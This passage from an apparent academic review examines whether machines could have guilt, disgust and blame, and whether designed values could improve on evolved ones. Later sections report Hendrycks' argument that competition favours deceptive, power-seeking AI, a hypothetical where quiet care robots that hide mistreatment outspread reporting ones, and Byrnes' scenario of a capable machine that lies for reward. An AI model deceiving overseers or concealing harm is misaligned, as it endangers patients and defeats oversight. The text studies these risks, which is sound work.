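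Strawson's account need not exclude machines permanently. He was writing about whether determinism would make blame unreasonable and did not discuss machines. He describes resentment mostly by its place in human relationships and says little about how it feels. If a robot could make demands on people, hear their excuses and later let the matter drop, it would have much of what he describes. He adds that people can take the objective attitude to normal adults too, to escape the strain of involvement, but cannot keep it up for long. They may find it just as hard to keep up towards a machine they talk to every day. That difficulty would be a fact about people and wouldn't show that the machine bears anyone good or ill will.

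Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that attempts to build ethics into machines misunderstand what ethics is. A moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and the force of what someone says about it depends partly on the life they have led. Someone who has nursed her own dying father can tell a family things about letting go that would sound hollow from a machine.

### Morality without minds

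In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defend a "mind-less morality" in which software can be a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without direct prompting, can adapt, and can do moral good or evil. They hold that an agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. People could therefore monitor a harmful program, alter it or shut it down without deciding whether it has a mind.

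Véliz rejects the separation of moral agency from praise and blame, because she thinks identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as open to both. She also worries that if a hospital can blame its software, the people who designed, bought and were supposed to supervise it may escape blame, and that locking a robot in a cell punishes nobody.

Even if Floridi and Sanders are right about moral agency, they have not shown that a machine can have a moral emotion, because a machine could be the source of a harm without feeling guilty about it. A better reply to Véliz comes from functionalism, which defines each kind of mental state by its causes and effects. For a functionalist, guilt is whatever state arises when an agent recognises that it has done wrong and motivates the agent to make amends. On this view, a machine with such a state would have guilt, whatever it was made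 of.

Functionalists can treat caring in the same way. On Swoboda and Lauwaert's functionalist view, a value ranks options and motivates a choice between them. They describe a politician who cares about both a forest and jobs, and who approves a chemical plant only if it has a good filtration system and the company replants trees. On this view, a machine that weighed the forest and the jobs in the same way, and acted on the result, would have the same values as the politician. Véliz would say that the machine only has a list with numbers attached. The dispute is over whether feeling moved by a reason is part of caring or only the form caring takes in creatures like us, and no experiment on the machine's behaviour would settle it.

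Her other reply, which is easier to test, is that instructions can only be proxies for moral reasons. A program told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccination, but the program would go wrong again in the next case they had not thought of. This objection is strong against a robot that runs on written rules but weaker against a machine that has learned from many examples. Such a machine can still learn bad proxies, as the artificial conscience that overlooked white lies seems to have done. Véliz may be right that machines will always do worse than people in unfamiliar cases, and researchers can check by testing both on such cases.

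Gudmunsen (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, offers a further reply based on how people recognise moral agents. He starts from the observation that people do this competently without knowing who is conscious. One could object that people reasonably assume other humans are conscious, or that a concept can have conditions nobody can check. Gudmunsen therefore limits the argument to non-humans, since people do not know which of them are conscious. He concludes that moral agency does not require consciousness, though he thinks it does require intentional states, which are states about something, such as beliefs and aims. He compares machines with companies and other groups. Many philosophers say that a group has an aim when its members' arrangements function as one, and he sees no reason to demand more of a machine.

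This argument is more persuasive about agency than about emotion. People who say a company intends to close a factory usually mean it literally, but when they say it feels guilty about the closure, they tend to mean that its managers do.

### The comparison with psychopaths

Mark Coeckelbergh, in *Moral Appearances* (2010), worried that a robot that followed moral rules without emotions would be like a psychopath. He suggested that appearing to have emotions might be enough, since people also have only appearances by which to judge one another. Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence alone would not make a machine a moral agent. Some psychopaths are more intelligent than most people, yet they show no real remorse and do not treat moral reasons as reasons.

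How worrying the comparison with psychopaths is depends on what they cannot do. Psychologists have studied this with a task that tests whether people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Even young children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, James Blair (1995) gave such a task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. The psychopaths did not make the distinction, and were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

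Blair found that psychopaths treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, saying that these would be wrong even with permission. He had expected them to treat harming people as a mere breach of convention. He suspected that they wanted to show how much they had reformed. If so, we cannot tell from his study whether they were unable to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention or were exaggerating their respect for rules.

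In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 prisoners who varied in how psychopathic they were. They gave the prisoners a list of acts, told them that people consider half of the acts wrong even if no rule forbids them, and asked them to pick out that half, so that a prisoner could not make a good impression by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

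The later study is the better guide because it was much larger and harder to game, and its result fits the view of Malle and colleagues that people need little emotion to notice a violation. But the prisoners in it had to say what other people consider wrong, which someone can learn without agreeing. Véliz similarly describes psychopaths as able to report other people's moral views while having no convictions of their own. A machine without feelings could probably learn to sort acts in the same way, but the study gives no reason to think it would care about the answer.

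The comparison with psychopaths is also unfair to machines in one respect. Psychopaths are dangerous partly because they want things such as money, sex and status, and feel little that would stop them from hurting people to get them. A robot that delivers linen has no such wants unless its developers add them or it acquires them in training. It could still do a lot of harm while pursuing a harmless goal, because it would have nothing like guilt to hold it back.

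Psychopaths also cannot show what a being with no feelings at all would be like, since they feel pleasure and pain. Véliz accepts this and says that feeling is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate pain better also tend to be more callous, which suggests to her that feeling one's own pain less contributes to indifference to other people's. This is a correlation, however, and something else, such as general fearlessness, might cause both.

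### Values that someone else installed

Suppose that a machine could feel after all. Its guilt might still not be its own. The second objection can be put as follows:

1. An agent's guilt or anger is its own only if the values behind it are its own.
2. An agent's values are not its own if another agent installed them.
3. Developers install the values of a designed machine.
4. So a designed machine's guilt or anger is not its own.

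Gudmunsen discusses an objection of this kind to artificial moral agents, though he is concerned more with autonomy and responsibility than with emotion. The objection bears on guilt because feeling guilty about a wrong involves seeing oneself as responsible for it. If designed machines are never responsible for what they do, their guilt is always mistaken.

The main support for the second premise comes from stories about manipulation. In one by Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work. Her colleague Beth works less and enjoys a varied life, so their dean has scientists secretly rewrite Beth's values to match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses doing so. Many philosophers think Ann is responsible for how she lives and Beth is not. Since the two have the same psychology, the difference in responsibility seems to come from how they acquired it.

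Another of Mele's stories is closer to design. A being called Diana assembles a zygote atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will do exactly what she wants. Nobody overrides Ernie's values, because he had none before Diana acted. For this reason John Martin Fischer, who thinks that manipulating an adult can remove the adult's responsibility, holds that someone like Ernie is responsible for what he does. If Fischer is right, it matters whether developers build a robot from scratch or retrain one that already has settled values, because the retrained robot is more like Beth.

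The usual reply to the objection is that humans did not choose their dispositions either. Nobody decides to like sugar or to be moved by a crying baby, and nobody could have chosen their first values without already having other values to choose by. Harry Frankfurt held that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that what counts is the sort of person someone is now. Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe similarly argue that a condition excluding machines because somebody designed them would fail to distinguish them from humans.

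The parallel holds for control. A person has no more say over the genes she starts with than a robot has over its first reward function. If values belonged only to agents who had chosen them from the beginning, nobody would have values of their own. But a manufacturer usually wants its robots to do something specific, whereas evolution has no goals.

Gudmunsen thinks this makes a difference, and explains why using Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's theory of causation. An action may have many causes, but its "causal source" is the one most reliably connected with it when circumstances vary. If you decide to go home, your decision is normally the source of your going, even if a flat tyre could have stopped you. Gudmunsen argues that the source of a designed machine's behaviour is usually the act of design. If the designers had wanted different behaviour, they would have built a different machine,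 and under different conditions they would have changed the design to get the same behaviour.

He proposes that an agent does not act autonomously if the causal source of its action is something another agent did, even if that other agent did not intend the action. Natural forces and chance do not have this effect. Parents cause a child to exist, but random and cellular processes determine which genes the child gets, so inherited dispositions leave people autonomous. Upbringing may be the source of some habits and tastes but not of most of what a person does. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth might well not count as autonomous.

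Gudmunsen accepts that Beth would be autonomous if she walked through a freak electrical field that happened to change her values exactly as the scientists did. This is an awkward consequence of the proposal, because she would be no different from the manipulated Beth and would have had no more say in the change. It is hard to see why her new values would be more her own. The clear difference is that there is somebody else to blame when scientists make the change. For a hospital deciding who should answer for a robot's mistake, that difference may matter most.

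Unlike evolution, developers also have interests of their own, such as selling robots, and can later change what a robot values. Humans can examine some of their evolved dispositions and resist them, as people do when they realise that a birthmark has put them off someone. A machine that could examine its values and keep or reject them would have a better claim to call them its own, but that claim would be weaker if its makers had also fixed the outcome.

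Gudmunsen thinks that existing designed agents are not autonomous, including those made by ordinary machine learning, but he does not conclude that designed agents never could be. Choosing a machine's desires at random would not help much, because the designers would still have written the list to choose from. He prefers to let artificial agents evolve, so that selection rather than a designer becomes the main source of what they do. His template is the evolution of human morality in three stages: biological dispositions to help, such as those of bees; psychological capacities such as emotional reactions to others' intentions, which chimpanzees have; and moral concepts, which probably only humans have. Designers would still have to be careful, because their choices in setting up the process could steer the result.

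He wants such agents partly because their moral outlook would not be human and might expose human biases. But the less designers control the result, the less they can do to make sure it is good. A population of machines could evolve something like antisocial punishment as well as something like guilt.

Language models are hard to classify in this debate. Gudmunsen counts generative AI as designed, but the values a model learns from human text weaken the link between what its developers intended and what it does. The people who wrote the text are also agents, but no single writer is the source of the model's values.

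### If the guilt hurt

Building a machine that really felt guilt or shame would mean building one that suffers. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that conscious machines might one day far outnumber people. There is no good theory of consciousness or suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk, and he considers it unethical to take such a large, incalculable risk.

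He lists four things that a system needs in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own.
- It can be in states that are bad for it and that it wants to end.
- It cannot experience those states as mere representations. He compares this to looking through a window without being able to see the glass.

All four are necessary, so a system that lacks any of them cannot suffer. He does not claim that they are sufficient.

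Anyone trying to copy human guilt in full would be trying to supply most of this list, because guilt is unpleasant, is about oneself, and is hard to step back from. Metzinger also sees a commercial temptation to build machines that suffer. Suffering could help a machine learn faster if it gave the machine a motive that worked across many kinds of task and that the machine could not switch off. A machine's guilt about harming patients would be useful to a hospital for much the same reasons.

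Krzanowski, in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), replies that the argument is unsound because it rests on a category error. According to Salazar's review, the paper's main complaint is that Metzinger assumes conscious AI systems would be cognitively equivalent to human beings, which is far from reality. This objection counts against predictions of human-like suffering, but Metzinger says that machine suffering might be quite unlike ours, and that a system of low intelligence might suffer intensely. His four conditions do not mention human-level thought. A stronger criticism is that he gives no estimate of how likely machine suffering is, though he would answer that not knowing the likelihood is his reason for caution.

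Another reply is to keep the benefits of suffering but remove one of its conditions. Metzinger quotes a suggestion by Agarwal and Edelman (2020) that a machine might continue to avoid bad states while recognising them as representations. It would be conscious of something like guilt without being controlled by it. Agarwal and Edelman note that this would take more computation, which Metzinger thinks explains why evolution so rarely produced such minds. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) also considers whether a system could have the function of suffering without the suffering itself, but raises doubts about this.

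There is a particular reason to doubt that a machine could have guilt. If Robert Frank is right that moral emotions work as commitment devices, guilt has to be hard to override. A robot that could treat its guilt as just another signal might set it aside whenever it got in the way. But software can be hard to override without being painful. A programmer can make it impossible for a robot to skip the second check on a dose, and nobody supposes that this causes the robot pain. Guilt seems to bind humans because it evolved to be painful, but engineers may be able to make a robot's guilt binding in other ways.

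The simplest course would be to build machines without consciousness, which would also suit those who think ethical robots are better without emotions. The difficulty for Metzinger is that nobody knows how to make sure a machine is not conscious. He recommends treating any system that can form even a rudimentary conscious self-model as an object of moral concern, but without a theory of consciousness, developers may not be able to tell which systems those are.

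### What the objections rule out

If Véliz is right, the care robot that gave a patient the wrong dose cannot feel guilty as long as machines feel nothing. It can still behave like a guilty person and have a state that functions like guilt, though she would expect that state to fail in some unfamiliar cases. Whether it could share the mechanism of human guilt depends on whether feeling is part of that mechanism. If it is, an unfeeling machine cannot have the whole mechanism, and a machine that did have it would be an exception to her third premise.

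The objection from installed values is about responsibility and does not rule out any of the four senses of "reproduce". After the scientists have finished with her, Beth behaves as Ann does, has the same internal states and presumably feels the same things, but according to the objection she is not responsible for them. A robot could therefore feel terrible about the wrong dose even though its manufacturer and the hospital were to blame. Metzinger's argument gives developers a reason to stop at reproducing function if they can, but he does not claim that any of the four kinds of reproduction is impossible.

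## Arguments over whether designed values could improve on evolved ones

Natural selection spreads traits that help their bearers leave descendants, whether or not those traits benefit anyone else. Developers can aim at something else. For instance, they could give the ward robot the part of anger that makes a person go to the bedside and leave out the part that makes people enjoy revenge.

One worry about designing values is that people often do harm when they tamper with what evolution produced. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900, even though doctors were only trying to repair the body. Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about drugs and genetic changes that might enhance humans, but much of their reasoning also applies to choosing which human traits to copy in a machine.

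### Three reasons an evolved trait might be improvable

Bostrom and Sandberg ask why, if a proposed improvement would be so good, humans have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and think three kinds of answer are satisfactory. Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, people may want something other than reproductive success, or evolution may have been unable to produce the better version. If nobody can find such an answer, the proposal deserves suspicion.

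Some people now benefit from aspirin, which slows clotting, because conditions have changed. Fast-clotting blood was worth its risks when wounds were common, but the risks now matter more. Disgust evolved among people who had no way to find out whether a stranger with sores was infectious, whereas a hospital can test him and give its staff gloves. Blame presumably evolved in small groups, where only a few dozen people could reproach anyone. Today thousands of strangers can reproach one person online for the same remark, and none of them has to judge whether the total is too much. Stigma also follows people further now. A man with a reputation for cheating could once leave it behind by moving away, but any employer who checks can now find a person's criminal record.

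People also want things that selection did not favour. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. They suggest very compassionate people would have left fewer descendants because they could not credibly threaten savage retaliation, spared enemies who later came back, and gave more help than they got in return. Everyone else might welcome these effects. The same reasoning applies to the harsher emotions. If Robert Frank is right that anger works as a threat, it protects the interests of the angry person, who may be a bully. Disgust protects the person who feels it but harms whoever that person avoids. Stigma can bring land and jobs to those who exclude others, so a designer who cares about both groups can easily explain why evolution did not remove it.

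Evolution could not build some things at all. No animal has diamond teeth, because living cells cannot make diamond. Humans have no organ that detects a virus across a room, so disgust relies on appearances, but a robot can look up a laboratory result. Milder blame faces a different obstacle, which also keeps peacocks' tails long. Peacocks as a species would probably be better off with smaller tails, but a single peacock that grew one would not find a mate. Similarly, a person who was alone in giving up retaliation might be victimised by everyone else, while a manufacturer can remove it from all its robots at once. Stigma is hard to undo in humans because nobody can correct a false rumour in every head that holds it. A hospital can delete a false tag from all its robots overnight, but it could also add one just as quickly.

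These answers are more convincing for disgust than for blame, because researchers agree more about why disgust evolved. When a trait has several incompatible explanations, Bostrom and Sandberg advise testing a proposal against each. Suppose a ward robot is designed never to get angry. If anger evolved to deter people from harming the angry person, the robot needs another deterrent, such as a report that obliges the ward manager to act. If condemnation evolved to help bystanders take the same side, a calm public statement might be enough, as long as the staff treat it as a reason to side with the patient. The design could work on either theory, but a designer who considered only one might leave out something the robot needs.

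### The cost of a false alarm

Disgust makes people avoid many people who could not infect them. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares defences of this kind to a smoke detector, which people set to go off even for burnt toast because missing a real fire would be much worse. Simple algebra shows when so many false alarms are worthwhile, and why they may not be in a machine.

Let *p* be the chance that a stranger is infectious, *L* the cost of catching the infection, and *A* the cost of wrongly shunning someone healthy. Going near the stranger costs *pL* on average, and keeping away costs (1 − *p*)*A*. Keeping away is therefore cheaper when

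*pL* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently *p* > *A*/(*A* + *L*).

The table shows this threshold for four agents and what each would do about a stranger with a 5% chance of being infectious. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Agent | *A* | *L* | Threshold | At a 5% chance of infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who counts only their own losses | 1 | 99 | 1% | Keeps away |
| A person who also counts the harm to the one shunned | 9 | 99 | 8% | Goes near |
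| A machine that counts that harm and cannot fall ill | 9 | 1 | 90% | Goes near |
| The same machine, if it could carry the infection to other patients | 9 | 81 | 10% | Goes near |

If the person in the first row met a hundred such strangers, he would shun 95 healthy people to avoid five infectious ones. By his own reckoning he would be right, because his average loss is 0.95 if he keeps away and 4.95 if he goes near. For the machine that cannot fall ill, the average losses are 8.55 for keeping away and 0.05 for going near.

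Better values, which count the harm to other people, raise the threshold only from 1% to 8%. The rest of the increase, to 90%, comes from having a body that cannot catch the disease. Most of that advantage disappears if the machine moves from bed to bed without disinfecting its hands.

The formula also assumes that shunning an infectious person does that person no harm. This is false on a hospital ward, because infectious patients need care too. If keeping away does harm *A* whether or not the patient is infectious, it is worthwhile only when *pL* is greater than *A*. A machine with *A* = 9 and *L* = 1 would then never keep away from anyone.

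The same calculation works for blame, with *L* as the harm of letting a guilty person off and *A* as the harm of blaming an innocent one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read that as *A* = 10 and *L* = 1, a court should convict only when it is more than about 91% sure of guilt. People rarely wait for that much evidence when they gossip, so they have already designed institutions that blame more cautiously than they do themselves, though this took centuries and courts still convict innocent people.

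### Kass and Nussbaum on repugnance

Disgust might give false alarms about morality as well as about infection, but the bioethicist Leon Kass thinks people should still take it seriously. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) called for a ban on human cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. He accepts that revulsion is not an argument and that people have come to tolerate some things that once repelled them. But he thinks that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that nobody can put fully into words.

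Kass's examples are father-daughter incest (even with consent), sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He doubts that any argument can fully account for the horror of these acts, but he doesn't think this makes the horror suspect. He therefore treats widespread revulsion as some evidence that a thing is wrong, and holds that those who dismiss it as mere timidity or superstition have to make their case. He also gives reasons to oppose cloning, including that it would confuse a child's sense of identity and bring procreation closer to manufacture.

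Nussbaum (2004), a philosopher, replies in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies* that we can condemn most of these acts without relying on disgust. Murder and rape harm people who have not consented, a child cannot consent to incest, and sex with animals usually makes the animals suffer. The remaining examples involve corpses, including eating someone who died naturally. Nussbaum thinks we should reason about such cases rather than assume that our repugnance is wise.

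She then presents Kass with a dilemma. Many people have felt disgust at Jews, at mixed-race couples and at people with mental disabilities who appear in public. If Kass says this disgust was a good guide, he is defending something monstrous. If he says it was a bad one, he needs a way to distinguish good disgust from bad, and he does not offer one. People can also fail to feel disgust when it would be useful. In many societies racism has been too common to disgust people, and they may even admire sharp business practice.

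Kass's more modest claim, that revulsion puts the burden of argument on the other side, holds up better against this criticism than his claim that revulsion expresses deep wisdom. Revulsion may be worth investigating even if it is often mistaken. But how much scrutiny it deserves depends on its record, and disgust at unpopular groups has a terrible record. A designer could accept widespread revulsion as a reason to re-examine an untried medical procedure, yet give it no weight in a robot's decisions about how to treat a patient.

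Nussbaum draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin to explain why disgust is a poor guide. He had people sniff the same smell of decay from two vials. They usually liked it if he said it was cheese and found it repellent if he said it was faeces. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is gone, but they refuse even a sterilised cockroach. Nussbaum adds that disgust expresses a wish not to be an animal, and that people project the qualities they dislike in their own bodies, such as sliminess and smell, onto less powerful groups. This part of her account is more speculative, and researchers who think that disgust evolved to prevent infection would explain it differently. A designer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the cockroach example already shows that disgust can persist after the danger has gone.

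She does not object to all emotion. In an interview with Sanchez, *Discussing Disgust*, she said that parents angry about the murder of their child can give other people reasons to share their anger, whereas someone who finds gay men disgusting has no such reasons. Like Haidt, she associates disgust with wanting to get away, and she said that when certain American politicians disgust her, she fantasises about moving to Finland. This suggests giving the ward robot anger at wrongful harm and limiting its disgust to hygiene. Designers would still have to choose carefully what made the robot angry, since a wish for revenge probably lay behind some of the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found.

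### Leaving the emotions out

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson would leave out anger as well. They argued in *Machine Ethics* (2007) that emotions can lead people to stop following principles they accept. They thought a machine could take people's suffering into account without having emotions of its own.

In their part of a joint paper, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they welcome the fact that ethical machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They do not want machines to be able to act unethically, and they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for any bad behaviour. They recommend keeping a human involved in decisions where people disagree about what is right.

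Their argument is persuasive against emotions that drive out every other consideration. It is less persuasive against a state that rises after a wrong dose and makes the robot check later doses twice, because that state doesn't stop the robot from considering other things. A robot without emotions can also react out of proportion. If it halves its trust in a nurse after every complaint, then after five complaints it will give her reports about 3% of their original weight, even if all five were false.

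A different weakness comes from the fear of blame. In *Avoiding Blame By Preventing Life*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that if norms are a system for making people behave, each person's main moral priority becomes avoiding blame. The norms may produce good results on average, but when they stop doing so, individuals have little reason to fix them and mostly try to stay out of trouble under them.

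Designers might improve on human morality by making a robot nurse's fear of blame weaker than its concern for patients. Suppose a hospital requires two nurses to sign for every strong painkiller but has only one on the ward at night. Patients wait in pain until morning, and nobody can blame the nurse because she followed the rule. A robot with a human fear of blame would follow it too and say nothing. One that cared how long patients waited could obey the rule and also tell the manager every morning how many people it had kept in pain.

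In Hanson's own example, robots are going to take over most jobs, and people can make them either lively, with feelings and an inner life, or empty. He thinks anyone who wants a better world should prefer lively robots, provided the robots would find their lives worth living. He expects people who want to avoid blame to prefer empty ones, because few others will criticise how they treat them. About 700 people answered his Twitter poll in November 2018, and 77% of those who chose between the two preferred empty robots. He told them in the question that they would probably feel guilty about mistreating lively robots, which may have influenced them. When a reader repeated the poll without that remark, 12 of 17 people still chose empty robots. Neither Hanson nor the reader asked for reasons, and people who shared Metzinger's worry about machine suffering could have chosen empty robots to prevent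 it.

Hanson's argument also creates a difficulty for the Andersons. If designers take the blame for everything a robot does, they have a motive to build robots that nobody can complain about, and those may not be the robots that help patients most.

### What designers may overlook

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, compare their approach to a story by G. K. Chesterton. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one tells him to find out what the fence is for before deciding. The paper's example is sleep. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so a drug that lets people sleep less may have harmful effects that nobody has anticipated.

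Moral emotions may also have functions that a designer who regarded emotion only as a source of bias might miss. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex who could reason well about social problems but made ruinous decisions in their own lives. He concluded that emotion helps people choose by making some options feel bad before they have thought them through. But human brains evolved to work with emotion, so these cases do not show that a machine would need it.

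The legal scholar William Miller suggests that people need disgust to oppose cruelty properly. Nussbaum answers that people might keep their disgust and still base the law on something else. She also points out that societies have often enjoyed cruelty to powerless people. Her answer about the law helps humans, who already have disgust, more than it helps a designer, who has to decide whether to give it to a machine. If Miller is right, a robot without disgust might respond too weakly to the slap, and its makers would probably find this out only afterwards.

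When Sanchez asked Nussbaum whether widespread disgust might serve some hidden social purpose, she accepted the point for disgust at sour milk but not for disgust at groups of people. She said a response can be universal without being good, and gave men's domination of women as an example.

The argument from hidden functions is weaker for machines than for people in one way. Leaving disgust out of a new robot is less risky than removing it from a human brain, because no other part of the robot has evolved to depend on it. But the people around the robot may depend on one another's emotions. Suppose a ward replaces three of its four nurses with calm robots. An assistant who slaps a patient used to face four angry colleagues. Now he faces one, and the robots file reports for the manager to read later. Patients may be worse off as a result, even if each robot behaves perfectly well.

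Designers also make mistakes easily, even when researchers are measuring the results, as with the artificial conscience that improved behaviour in most categories but worsened it in deception. Someone also has to choose the numbers for *A* and *L*, and nobody has a common unit for the harms of loneliness and infection. People with different values usually resist a mistake in one person's values, but a mistake in a robot's values may be present in every copy, so that all the robots on a ward overlook the same wrong. Engineers can correct such a mistake much faster than evolution or upbringing could, but only if somebody notices it.

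### Judging values by evolved standards

A designer who sets the penalty for wrongly shunning a person at 9 is relying on a sense of fairness and sympathy, both of which evolution helped to shape. Darwin wrote that if humans had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Designers who evolved under those conditions would presumably build that duty into their machines and consider it an improvement.

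Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, develops this kind of worry into an argument against realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. It runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution has strongly influenced what humans value.
2. This influence either has some connection with independent truths about value or has none.
3. If it has none, we would need an enormous coincidence for our values to be mostly right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course.
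4. If it has a connection, realists have to explain it, most obviously by saying that ancestors who recognised the truth about value left more descendants. Science offers a simpler explanation. People who cared for their children had more surviving children, whether or not it is true that parents ought to care for them.
5. So realists must either doubt most of what they value or accept a poor scientific explanation.

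Street concludes that we should give up realism. She argues that if what is valuable depends on what people value, there is no coincidence to explain.

Designers face a problem whether or not realism is true. If it is true and Street's argument is sound, they have no good reason to think that the values they prefer are really better. If it is false, "better" can mean only better by standards that people hold or would come to hold, so designed values are evolved values that someone has sorted and extended.

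The usual reply is that people can revise their values by thinking about them. A woman who is uncomfortable around people with burn scars might realize that she would hate to be avoided for having them, and make herself sit beside a scarred man until she no longer minds. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek go further, arguing that reason can grasp some moral truths directly, such as that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. Natural selection is unlikely to have produced that belief.

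McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, rejects the claim that reflection is independent of evolution. People have to start from some sense of what is fair or cruel, and that sense evolved. The woman on the ward, for example, used sympathy to correct her disgust.

Katia Vavova defends realism in another way. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, she sums up the argument she opposes as the claim that you believe what you do only because you evolved to, so you are not justified in believing it. She replies that we need some idea of what morality is like to show that evolution probably misled us about it, and if we accept the argument, we cannot keep any. According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, she thinks such reasoning would lead to scepticism about everything.

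Designers can proceed before philosophers settle this. McKay's point is a problem for people who claim to know moral truths independent of all human attitudes. Someone who says that a robot would be better without disgust at burn scars can make the smaller claim that almost everyone would agree after learning the facts and imagining themselves in the man's place. This kind of reflection uses some evolved values to correct others, and it has already changed many people's views of disability and race. But it would not reveal a fault that all evolved values share. If all humans were indifferent to some kind of suffering, designers would probably build machines that were indifferent to it too.

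### Whether good values would last

Designed values could easily be more adaptive in the engineer's sense, adjusting quickly when conditions change. During an epidemic, a hospital could raise *L* in the morning and have its robots keep their distance by the afternoon, then lower it again when the danger passed. Human stigma often outlasts the danger by years. It is more doubtful that good values would be adaptive in the biologist's sense, and so survive and spread.

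Bostrom and Sandberg raise the problem for humans in a footnote about contraception. People value contraception because they want things other than as many children as possible. But they write that people who directly want many children, or who dislike contraceptives, might eventually replace everyone else. Values that depart from reproductive success leave room to improve on evolution, but that departure also makes them liable to disappear.

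The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will act on AI systems too. Selection requires only that variants differ, that later versions keep some of their traits, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, since developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and look after their own interests, because anyone who uses more scrupulous systems will fall behind.

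This could happen without anyone intending it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 90% of care robots report mistreatment and 10% keep quiet. Reports make trouble for the managers who buy robots, so the number of reporting robots grows by 20% a year and the number of quiet ones by 50%. After ten years, slightly more than half of all care robots are quiet, even though the number of reporting robots has grown every year and nobody has decided to get rid of them.

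Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection among AI systems resembles domestication more than natural selection in the wild. Breeders made dogs tame by selecting for tameness, and people can likewise select AI systems that are docile and do no harm. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that systems which escaped human control and copied themselves would be dangerous. Another objection is that software can be copied exactly. If a company gives all its robots the same values, selection cannot favour some of those robots' values over others', though it can still favour a rival company with worse values.

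Good conduct can survive competition. Humans evolved guilt while competing with one another, and if Frank is right, this was partly because honest people attract more partners. Families might prefer hospitals whose robots report mistreatment, which would give managers a reason to buy such robots.

Much therefore depends on who chooses and what they can see. A breeder soon finds out whether a dog bites, but a manager who buys quiet robots sees only that complaints have fallen, and the families see the same figures. If the robots had to report to an outside inspector, families could compare hospitals properly. Hendrycks recommends taking care over AI systems' motives, but also limiting what the systems may do and having institutions that encourage cooperation. A law requiring every care robot to report mistreatment would remove the quiet robots' advantage, because no manager could legally buy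 one.

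## Proposals to build human social drives into AI

Several researchers want to give AI systems some of the drives that make people care about one another. A law could make manufacturers build care robots that report mistreatment, but it would not make the robots care about their patients. Nobody has tested any of the researchers' proposals at scale, and most exist only as essays or short papers, so for now we can judge them only by reasoning about whether each mechanism would work as intended.

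The most detailed proposal comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), he imagines that somebody has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and built a machine that learns the same way. The machine is very capable, but it pursues its rewards with no concern for people and lies whenever that helps it get them. If its programmers asked him what reward function to write instead, he would start with the social drives that make many humans kind, and change them where necessary. He does not expect language models to develop into machines like this, so he is not proposing a way to train chatbots.

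His model of the brain, from *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), has two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out random and learns during a person's life. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified drives, such as those that make food pleasant to a hungry person and injury painful. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses this division, arguing that a learning machine can learn almost anything and the steering part determines what it is trained to learn. *Endogenous alignment* applies a similar idea to children. Adults can use rewards and punishments to teach a one-year-old not to hit because she already has instincts that make her teachable. The same treatment might teach a machine without such instincts only to avoid hitting anyone while an adult is looking.

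### Four drives from one circuit

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the steering subsystem produces rewards according to what people think others are feeling. Its effect depends on whether they regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about them. This gives four drives:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
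|---|---|---|
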